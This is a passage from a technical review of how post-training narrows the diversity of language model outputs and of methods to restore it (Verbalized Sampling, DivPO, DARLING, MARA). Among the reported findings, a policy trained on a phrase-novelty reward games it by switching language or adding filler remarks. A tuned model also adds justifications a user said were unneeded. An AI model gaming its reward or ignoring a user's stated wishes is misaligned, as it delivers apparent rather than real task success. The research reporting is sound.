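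The checkpoints follow three routes from one base model. For the Think route, Olmo's developers ran SFT on about 2.3 million responses containing step-by-step reasoning from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct route has the same three stages, but its SFT data came from more sources, including several GPT models, and left out the reasoning. The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

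The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring, so the figures apply only to the final answers.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

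SFT reduced diversity on the Think route but partly restored it on the Instruct route. Think SFT cut diversity to 38 per cent of the base level. The Instruct route started from that model, and SFT on the broader Instruct data raised diversity to 62 per cent. DPO then cut it to 39 per cent, removing more than a third of what remained. Comparing each stage only with the base model hides this starting point and makes SFT appear to cause most of the loss on both supervised routes.

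The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. These are the embedding distances for four of them:

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO | Instruct, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Contested values | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
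| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The stage responsible for the narrowing varies by task, even within one model. For stories and contested values, more than three quarters of the loss of diversity had occurred by the end of SFT on both routes. On news summaries, DPO removed about 70 per cent of the diversity that the Instruct model still had. On school mathematics, DPO increased diversity and the final reinforcement learning stage nearly halved it.

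As with the story prompts described earlier, responses on contested values became more varied in wording but narrower in meaning. EAD rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.70 in the final Instruct model and 0.74 in the final Think model, with almost all of the increase appearing by the end of SFT. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models express the same content in many different words. Some of the rise may come from reduced repetition. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, as davinci did in the story about the lawyer, and repetition within a response lowers EAD. However, lexical diversity fell on the news summaries in the table.

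### Why the 93 per cent figure needs care

The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence in favour of reinforcement learning than it seems, because these models had often improved very little. A model's variety is easier to preserve when training barely changes how it does the task. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time, whereas the final Think and Instruct models won more than 97 per cent of such comparisons. On school mathematics, the RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

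Some of the RL-Zero models did narrow sharply. On a set of general instructions, three of the six kept only 49 to 56 per cent of the base model's diversity. These three were trained with rewards for code, for following checkable instructions, and for a general mixture of tasks.

Sixteen samples may also be too few to reveal the loss of rare answers. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtake models trained with verifiable rewards when each gets many attempts at a problem. They took this as evidence that the training doesn't extend what a model can solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute that conclusion because some new problems do become solvable. But they also saw the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fall from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent late in training, while accuracy on one attempt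 hardly changed.

### Errors removed and answers lost

Some of the variety that post-training removes is variety among incorrect responses. To separate this from narrowing among correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 responses and over the correct ones alone, and compared how far each score fell.

As an example, suppose the distance between all responses falls from 0.40 to 0.20, while the distance between correct responses falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The overall drop is 0.20 and the drop among correct responses is 0.10. Half the loss is then genuine narrowing, and the other half comes from removing errors. The actual shares differ widely by task:

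| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct responses |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The defence that post-training mainly cleans up errors is therefore nearly right for HumanEval but mostly wrong for IFEval. The HumanEval figure depends on an embedding model built for ordinary prose, which may miss differences in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs and report that Think's are more alike than the base model's. But the scores they quote, 0.53 for Think and 0.89 for the base model, come from different sets of problems.

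Variety among correct answers is useful because developers often sample a model several times and take the most common answer. In one comparison, an Olmo RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and Olmo Think with its reasoning switched off each solved about 49 per cent of algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common answer raised its score by 15 percentage points and Think's by 7.

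The method can't be used for stories or questions about contested values, because no program can check whether a response is correct. Losing variety is hardest to justify on these tasks.

### What the Olmo 3 study leaves open

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns on the Think and Instruct routes to the composition of the training data. That is plausible, but the routes also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning. Comparing two routes through one model family at one size can't separate these influences. The low sampling temperature of 0.6 may also understate how varied the base model is in normal use.

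Some of the responses used in Olmo's SFT stage came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, which had themselves been through reinforcement learning. If that training had already narrowed their output, part of the diversity loss at this stage began with reinforcement learning in those models, and supervised training passed it on to Olmo, as it may have done with text-davinci-002.

No Olmo 3 route includes reinforcement learning against a learned reward. The preference stage is DPO, and the final stage uses verifiable rewards with no KL penalty. The study is good evidence that SFT can narrow a model severely, but it does not test whether classic RLHF does so as well. Kirk and colleagues did test this. They found a large drop in per-prompt diversity relative to a model that had already been through SFT, so SFT can't explain it.

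The two sets of results are consistent if each stage removes more variety when earlier stages have left more of it. Kirk and colleagues' supervised models were trained on human-written summaries, and their outputs were still quite varied when PPO began. Olmo's Think model had little variety left after SFT, so DPO could remove only a little more. West and Potts' games with the Tülu models fall in between. In hide and seek, SFT accounted for about half of the total decline and DPO for most of the rest, while in rock paper scissors DPO accounted for about two thirds.

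The Think and Instruct routes also finished close together, at 38 and 34 per cent of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data determines when a model loses diversity, but not how much it keeps. If so, broader supervised data alone would mostly delay the loss. Two routes are too few to establish this, particularly since one began from a checkpoint of the other.

### Chat templates

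The prompt format can account for some of the apparent effect of training. Chat models receive each request inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Base models usually receive plain text, so comparing the two often means changing the prompt as well as the weights.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, isolated the effect of the template by keeping each model fixed. On nine tasks, they gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests both with the full template and as bare instructions. The template lowered diversity in 41 of the 45 comparisons. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the embedding distance between completions of short everyday stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, they asked a model for a random news item 1,024 times. The bare request produced headlines on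 sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the templated request produced mostly science headlines.

Another experiment varied how much of the chat template the prompt included. Replacing the special markers with meaningless strings in the same layout, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", increased diversity only modestly. Outputs were most varied when nothing in the prompt suggested a conversation. Similarly, janus had noticed that a Python session lost much of its benefit inside a chat.

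A chat template doesn't narrow the output of a model that has never learned what the template means. SFT and preference training both use the template in every example, so the model probably learns to associate it with the assistant's habits. The template would then trigger narrowing that training had already caused. Because both stages normally use the same template, its effect doesn't show which stage is responsible.

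One of the five models, a version of Tülu 3 that had been through only SFT, was the most diverse on all nine tasks when the template was present. This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the models also differ in their pretraining and SFT data. Mistral 7B Instruct had also been through only SFT, but its embedding distance on longer stories was 0.37, compared with Tülu's 0.52.

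Karouzos and colleagues tested another kind of format, making the Think models answer without reasoning first, and reached a different conclusion. They report that this never restored diversity, which would place the narrowing in the weights. But for summaries of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning doubled the final Think model's embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Summary quality dropped sharply in the same test, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries. Skipping the reasoning made little difference for stories and contested values, which supports their conclusion for those tasks.

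### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

To settle how much each stage contributes, researchers would need to train several models from one base model and change one thing at a time. Comparing finished chat models, as in Mahapatra's study of 17 models, can't do this. Four comparisons would cover most of the disagreement:

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on responses from many people, against SFT on responses from one language model | The effect of the supervised data |
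| RLHF after SFT, against further SFT for the same number of steps | The effect of the reward, as distinct from extra training |
| RLHF straight from the base model, against RLHF after SFT | Whether RLHF narrows a model without earlier help |
| A reward model trained on real preferences, against one trained on shuffled preferences | The effect of raters' tastes, as distinct from drift during training |

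The shuffled-preference test matters because Kirk and colleagues' smallest model lost most of its per-prompt diversity with a reward model that was no more accurate than guessing. If a meaningless reward narrows the policy as much as a real one, better preference data won't prevent the narrowing. Running RLHF after SFT methods designed to preserve diversity would show whether RLHF removes the diversity they preserve.

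Researchers would need to give all the models the same prompts in the same format, sample at several temperatures, and collect enough responses to detect rare answers. They would also have to compare the models at equal quality, as judged by people or by a model not used in training. Otherwise a method could appear to preserve diversity because it had achieved little, as the RL-Zero models did with stories. Researchers should report the KL divergence from both the base model and the reference policy.

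If RLHF applied directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produced responses as good as those from the usual SFT-then-RLHF sequence and much more varied, the supervised data would account for most of the narrowing. If the responses were just as narrow, removing or improving SFT would only move the loss of diversity to a later stage.

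## Whether prompting or sampling can bring the diversity back

A model that tells every user the same joke may still be able to tell other jokes. If a different prompt or sampling setting produces them, training has only hidden the base model's variety, and users can recover it. If only further training can produce them, the variety is gone for practical purposes, even though every response still has some tiny probability. Experiments on creative writing suggest that much of the variety is hidden, and that changing the request recovers more of it than changing the sampling settings. Experiments on contested values show a more serious loss, where a model stops following a view even when the prompt asks it to.

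### Why raising the temperature helps so little

The simplest remedy is a higher sampling temperature. At temperature $T$, the software raises each possible token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Any $T$ above 1 shifts probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones, good or bad.

Suppose a tuned model gives one word a 97 per cent chance of coming next and a good alternative 2 per cent. A thousand words that make no sense there share the last 1 per cent equally.

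| Temperature | Favoured word | Good alternative | Any nonsensical word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 3% | 74% |

Raising the temperature increases the probability of nonsense words fastest because there are so many of them. The good alternative stays below 5 per cent at every temperature, so raising the temperature adds errors long before it adds useful variety.

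Developers therefore often combine temperature with a cut-off. One such rule, min-p, discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In this example, min-p removes all the nonsense if the fraction is one tenth and the rule is applied after the temperature. At $T$ = 2, the favoured word is then chosen 87 per cent of the time and the alternative 13 per cent. At $T$ = 1.25, min-p also discards the alternative, so the model always picks the favoured word.

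A probability cut-off also doesn't distinguish between having several good words to choose from and being unsure which word is right. In an example from *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is adding up the cost of sports equipment and has to write the price of a pair of cleats. Its most probable next token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115. If the sampler draws 30 instead, the model continues "30 − 20 = 10" and ends with 105.

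Their remedy, selective sampling, uses a high temperature only where choosing a less probable token does little harm. They collected solutions that were correct when the model always chose its most probable token. At each position, they substituted other likely tokens, let the model finish, and checked whether the final answer was still right. They trained a small classifier to predict this risk from the model's internal state. During generation, the model takes its most probable token where the classifier predicts a high risk and samples at the high temperature everywhere else.

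On three sets of mathematics problems, selective sampling gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than min-p did at high temperatures, though the difference was small at temperatures of 0.5 and below. Troshin and colleagues measured variety in the wording of correct solutions, so the result doesn't show that the model found more ways to solve a problem. The method's classifier also learns from answers that a program can check, and stories have no such answers. Choosing where to sample doesn't help if the model gives a high probability to only one word in the places where a story's plot is decided.

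### Asking for several responses at once

Verbalized Sampling changes the prompt rather than the sampler, so it needs no access to a model's weights or probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proposed it alongside their theory of typicality bias. The prompt asks the model for five responses in one reply, sampled at random from the full range of possibilities, each with a numerical probability. A program or a user can then draw one at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. To get more unusual responses, the prompt can ask only for those with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.

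Asking a tuned model for several replies at once increases diversity even if the model always gives its most probable reply, because the request changes which reply is most probable. If asked for one coffee joke, the model gives the most typical one. If asked for five, it has to offer different jokes, because a list that repeated the same joke five times would be very improbable. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for a plain list leads the model to treat the items as equally likely, whereas also asking for each item's probability leads it to approximate the distribution it learned in pretraining.

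The published examples of Verbalized Sampling include stories that begin with the words "Without a goodbye". Three separate requests made without the method each produced a story in which a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

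Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting across poems, stories and jokes. The table shows some individual results, with embedding distance as a percentage and a quality score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in brackets.

| Task and model | One response per call | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems, GPT-4.1 | 10.6 (68.6) | 10.6 (65.6) | 15.2 (63.7) |
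| Poems, Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.2 (61.4) | 21.4 (60.6) | 22.4 (61.1) |
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 (65.6) | 22.2 (66.4) | 28.2 (65.0) |
| Poems, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 12.4 (48.7) | 24.2 (41.5) | 28.0 (41.5) |
| Stories, GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (59.7) | 27.8 (54.9) | 29.2 (54.5) |
| Jokes, GPT-4.1 | 27.0 (84.3) | 58.0 (83.3) | 60.2 (83.4) |

In five of the six rows, most of the improvement comes from asking for a plain list of several responses, and including probabilities adds another 1 to 6 points. In the sixth, GPT-4.1's poems, the plain list did not increase diversity. With OpenAI's o3, poems from the plain list were slightly more diverse than those from Verbalized Sampling.

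Zhang and colleagues describe the quality as comparable to other methods, which is true on average but not for every model. GPT-4.1's poems lost about 5 points of quality and Llama's about 7. A version that also asks the model to think step by step raised both the diversity and quality of Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems, but for GPT-4.1 it raised diversity to 25.6 and lowered quality to 60.5. The team also reports that larger models benefit more, but this doesn't hold for every family. On poems, the basic method added 4.6 points of diversity for GPT-4.1 and 6.4 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

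In these tests, Zhang and colleagues kept all five responses from each of six calls, rather than drawing one from each list, and compared the 30 results with 30 from separate direct requests. Keeping all five has a limited effect on the score, because only 60 of the 435 pairs among the 30 responses come from the same call. The score therefore mostly reflects differences between calls, which is close to what users would see if each picked one of their five responses at random.

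Human raters also found more variety with Verbalized Sampling. They scored pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average rose from 1.90 with direct prompting to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. The plain list did almost as well for jokes, at 2.93, but barely improved on direct prompting for stories, at 2.76. The story result suggests that raters judging plots found less variety in the plain lists than the embedding scores implied.

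The other checks showed little harm from Verbalized Sampling. On 300 factual questions, the model's top answer was right 32.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.0 per cent for direct prompting. On 353 harmful requests, six models refused 97.5 per cent of the time with Verbalized Sampling and 98.2 per cent without it. Its advantage over direct prompting held in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures between 0.4 and 1.4, and combining it with temperature changes worked well.

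In a test with simulated conversations, Zhang and colleagues drew one response at a time. Each model played a person being persuaded to give to charity. They compared the models' donations with those of real participants by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is zero for a perfect match. Averaged over nine models, the gap was 0.39 with direct prompting and 0.29 with a plain list. It fell to 0.25 when the software drew from five candidates according to their stated probabilities, and to 0.20 when the model chose how many candidates to write and the software picked one at random. The improvement therefore did not require the stated probabilities. A small Llama model fine-tuned on the real conversations had a smaller gap still, at 0.12.

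### Whether the recovered variety is the base model's

Zhang and colleagues claim that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, but the figure comes from a test on poems alone. They compared checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B with the Llama 3.1 base model it was trained from, using embedding distance to measure diversity. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. Direct prompting scored 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling stayed at around 30 per cent. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling retained 66.8 per cent of the base model's score and direct prompting retained 23.8 per cent, so Verbalized Sampling closed a little over half of the gap between direct prompting and the base model.

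This figure measures how much the poems differ from one another, not whether they resemble the base model's poems. Two sets can be equally varied and have no theme in common.

Matching the base model's distribution is harder than recovering variety, because each kind of response must also appear in the right proportion. In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state and compared the probabilities in their written answers with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the web shares was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. It was 0.44 for a list that names every state once, even though such a list has the greatest possible variety.

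The match is impressive, but it's indirect evidence about a base model. How often web pages mention California can differ from how often a base model would name it when asked for a state. A tuned model may also assign California a high probability because it has learned that the state is large and famous. Neither company has published the base version of its model, so outsiders can't make the direct comparison.

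### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models that can state probabilities can also act on them. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, then called it 200 times at temperature 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so it was using the percentages, but only to choose the likelier option. On each of five such target distributions, at least 98 per cent of calls returned the same option. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent.

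Always answering A is a sensible way to guess the next outcome, but it is useless for simulating a population. Training on single correct answers may encourage models to treat the task as guessing the next outcome.

To locate the failure, Jang and colleagues looked at the model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a model that gave A a 70 per cent chance and B 30 per cent would have a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. They found gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 nats between the top two options, which means the narrowing had happened before sampling.

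These gaps also explain why raising the temperature fails to restore diversity. With a gap of 14 nats, the less likely option would appear about once in 1.2 million draws at temperature 1, and about once in 1,100 at temperature 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17, and even with the smallest gap it would require about 4.4.

GPT-4o described the whole distribution almost perfectly when asked for it in one call. Error here is total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of outcomes. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, always answering A has an error of 0.30. Descriptions had an average error of 0.03, while eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including step-by-step reasoning, had errors between 0.43 and 0.52. But the tasks specified the target percentages, so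 an accurate description required little more than repeating them.

A test with real surveys is more informative, because the model had to supply the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different people, with one call per person, and separately asked it once for the distribution of answers. The simulated people's answers had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the distribution the model gave directly. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, the model gave the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the pairs of person and question.

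Base models had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Across five targets, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B had average errors of about 0.20, while their instruction-tuned versions averaged 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 respectively. In OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after training on verifiable rewards. The paper's title is too sweeping, however, because on a 70/30 target Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an error of only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base version.

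If a model can state the right proportions, ordinary software can make the random draw, as in Verbalized Sampling. Some simulations need a separate answer from each imagined person. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the placement of the person's description, which reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect on the variety of answers.

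A model's description of a distribution can also be consistent but wrong. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. Each model's most probable choices settled quickly over repeated questioning, but different models gave very different distributions. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13 per cent of cases, and switching between sizes changed the distribution more than changing the details of the prompt. At most one of these distributions can be right, so a description needs checking against real data before anyone relies on it.

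### When a model can no longer take the other side

Variety and proportions describe a model's output when the user leaves the choice open, while steerability is about how it responds when asked for a particular view. A model that recommends a fixed itinerary by default might still plan a flexible trip for anyone who asks, in which case its narrow default would do little harm.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether narrow training leaves this ability intact. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite sides of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, a choice that reflects a person's attitude to uncertainty. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs. They applied SFT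 to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately used artificial training to isolate the effect of one-sided pressure, and they don't present the results as a description of deployed models. Every SFT example favoured the same side, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims and values.

The test used 1,536 questions left out of training, including all those about work and family. During SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all of them early in the first pass through the data. To measure steerability, the test used prompts that described one side as a principle, with an instruction to follow it even against the model's usual recommendation. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow each side when instructed. All three models began highly steerable and became less so as training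 continued, and Llama 3.1 ended near zero.

DPO and RLHF produced the same kind of loss, which grew as the KL penalty weakened. In the RLHF runs, β ranged from 0.2 down to 0.001. Because each question had only two possible answers, the team could compute the objective exactly without sampling responses. The result therefore can't be explained by random drift between equally good answers, which narrowed Wang and colleagues' route-finding model. But the team did only one run per setting, so the experiments don't show how much the outcome varies by chance.

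Steering could have failed because the models refused to take the other side despite understanding it, or because they could no longer identify which action it called for. To distinguish these explanations, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked only which of the two actions expressed it. Recognition declined at nearly the same rate as steerability. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, and only a small share fitted the refusal explanation.

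Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama 3.1 models from SFT on recognition questions alone, covering both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on the held-out questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of prompt have similar wording and training on one may transfer directly to the other.

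The joint decline also has a simpler explanation. Each test requires a correct answer for both sides, so a model that has learned to pick the trained side's action whatever the prompt asks will fail both tests. Results from models writing in their own words, without answer options, support this explanation. Steerability declined later in that setting, and some checkpoints that no longer chose the other side's action could still argue for it, although that ability also declined with further training.

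### Changing the weights or changing the request

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their Olmo 3 experiments that changes at inference time can't restore diversity on their own. They tested removing the model's visible reasoning, not asking for several responses at once, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Verbalized Sampling.

Even if the narrowing is in the weights, as Karouzos and colleagues argue, a different prompt can still recover some diversity. The same weights produce a different distribution for every prompt, and training may narrow the replies to "write a story" far more than the replies to "write five stories". The Tülu results fit this account, since the same DPO checkpoint was nearly three times as diverse with Verbalized Sampling as with direct prompting. They also give some support to Karouzos and colleagues, because Verbalized Sampling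 recovered only part of the base model's diversity, and only on poems.

Dierking and colleagues' models fit the Olmo 3 conclusion better. On multiple-choice questions, they no longer followed an explicit instruction to take the other side, and the remedy that restored this ability changed the weights. Asking such a model for five answers would help only if it could still write an answer for the other side, as some checkpoints could when answering in their own words.

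## Whether training can raise reward without losing diversity

Developers can always limit the loss of diversity by training less, but this gives up some of the reward. Newer methods change the preference data, the reward or the objective to avoid this trade-off. Several produce more varied output than ordinary preference training at a similar reward, although the gains are usually smaller on measures that the training didn't target.

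### Older controls

Raising β is the oldest remedy, but it gives up some reward, as the earlier example with four responses showed. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a developer can't raise β freely, because a policy held close to the original model is less aligned with human preferences. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty didn't even increase diversity.

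Stopping a run early works in much the same way, because it preserves unusual good responses only by also preserving bad ones that further training would have removed. The pretraining term in InstructGPT reduced reward less, but it does little to protect diversity, because a policy can predict a news article well and still give the same poem to every user who asks for one.

### Choosing different preference pairs

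Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes which responses it compares. Ordinary DPO pipelines often sample many responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and train the policy to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. DivPO instead trains the policy to prefer a rare high-scoring response to a common low-scoring one.

A threshold ρ decides which responses count as good or poor. If the scores for a prompt range from 2 to 10 and ρ is 25 per cent, responses scoring at least 8 are good and those scoring 4 or less are poor. The method then picks the least typical good response and the most typical poor one. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of typicality: the model's own probability for the response, how often its words appear in the other responses, and a rating from another language model. When the measure is the model's own probability,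 the training data favours improbable text among good responses, which roughly reverses the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in human ratings.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, the model named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues drew 10,000 responses from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid responses. The average was 8.5 per cent after DPO with freshly sampled responses and 54.1 per cent after the equivalent version of DivPO. The two models scored about equally on a separate reward model, at 0.139 for DPO and 0.141 for DivPO. The difference in diversity is 45.6 percentage points, a more than sixfold increase, although the abstract reports it as 45.6 per cent.

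This is a favourable case for the method, because any valid response earned full reward, so varying the responses did not lower it. In a harder test, models had to list five keywords for a story with a given title. DivPO with ρ at 30 per cent used 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4 per cent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of 16 lists from the DPO model included "witness". The DivPO model used 58 distinct words across its 16 lists, compared with 31 for DPO, at the same average reward.

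The gain was smaller for whole stories:

| Model that chose the keywords | Different words across 16 stories | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At ρ = 10 per cent, DivPO recovers about half of the variety that DPO lost and gives up little reward. Larger values of ρ give more variety than the starting model but less reward. The DivPO model supplied only the keywords for these stories, and the original Llama model turned them into paragraphs. The test therefore shows that varied keywords lead to more varied wording, but not whether DivPO changes how a model tells a story.

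Developers can also protect variety before preference training begins. *Entropic Distribution Matching in Supervised Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2024), cited by Lanchantin and colleagues, replaces the standard SFT loss with one that favours a more even spread of probability. The later stages then start with more variety, but they could still remove it.

### Rewarding responses for being different

A reward model normally scores each response alone, so its scores don't reflect whether eight responses contain the same joke. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for such repetition with a method called DARLING. The method samples several responses to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which ones are equivalent in meaning. It then multiplies each response's ordinary reward by a diversity score, which is the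 share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning.

If a model writes four jokes about programming and two are the same pun on "bug", each pun differs from two of the other three jokes and has a diversity score of 2/3. The other two jokes score 1. If all four have a quality reward of 6, multiplying quality by diversity gives combined rewards of 4, 4, 6 and 6. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so training on quality alone would not favour any of the jokes. Training on the combined reward makes the repeated pun less likely and the other two jokes more likely.

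Multiplying the quality reward by a diversity score gives a worthless response no reward for being unusual, provided that its quality reward is zero. This is true in mathematics, where a wrong answer gets a reward of 0. A learned reward model's scores have no natural zero, and if a response has a negative score, multiplying it by a higher diversity score lowers the reward further. Developers therefore have to choose the zero point carefully.

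The strongest evidence that reward and variety can rise together comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on 10,000 real user requests. The win rate below is adjusted for length and comes from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column shows how many of ten responses were different from each other, as measured by NoveltyBench.

| Training | Win rate | Different responses |
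| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaling | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Quality × unusual wording | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Standard GRPO removed more than half of the model's variety, while DARLING kept all of it. DARLING's win rate was also 6.4 points higher, but part of that advantage comes from a change in how rewards are scaled. Standard GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies trivial differences when the rewards are close together, and DARLING leaves this step out. Removing the step from GRPO accounts for 3.8 points, so the remaining 2.6 are a fairer estimate of what the diversity score adds. On a set of difficult prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1 per cent and GRPO's was 33.9 per cent, a small loss that could be due to chance.

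The second-to-last row of the table shows the result of replacing the classifier with a count of four-token phrases that appear in no other response. The human preference score, as estimated by GPT-4o, barely falls, but the model produces far fewer distinct ideas. On competition mathematics, this reward lowered single-attempt accuracy below that of GRPO. Li and colleagues found that the policy often exploited the reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

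DARLING outperformed GRPO when it used a classifier trained to compare mathematical solutions. The researchers started from the base version of Qwen3 4B, which had no instruction tuning, and averaged results across four competitions. The base model solved 14.3 per cent of problems in one attempt and 50.2 per cent in 128 attempts. GRPO raised these figures to 23.4 and 53.4 per cent, and DARLING raised them to 26.9 and 61.0 per cent. So training can raise accuracy and widen the range of problems a model solves with many attempts, at least where a program can check the answers.

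In one published example, a user asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and says there is no need to explain the choice. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but adds a long justification to each. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy responses as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, although the user had said they didn't need any.

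### Giving every good response the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues take a more direct route and change the rewards until the optimum is spread out. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference policy and calls it the anchor, $z$. Every good response $y$ then gets the reward

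$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. The rarer a good response is under the reference policy, the larger its bonus, which makes the response exactly as probable as the anchor at the optimum.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A 95 per cent of the time and response B 5 per cent, both are correct and have a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. Ordinary training would leave the ratio at 19 to 1. MARA makes A the anchor and raises B's reward by 0.1 × log 19, or 0.29. In the formula for the optimum, that bonus multiplies B's probability by $e^{0.29/0.1}$, which is 19, so the two responses become equally likely.

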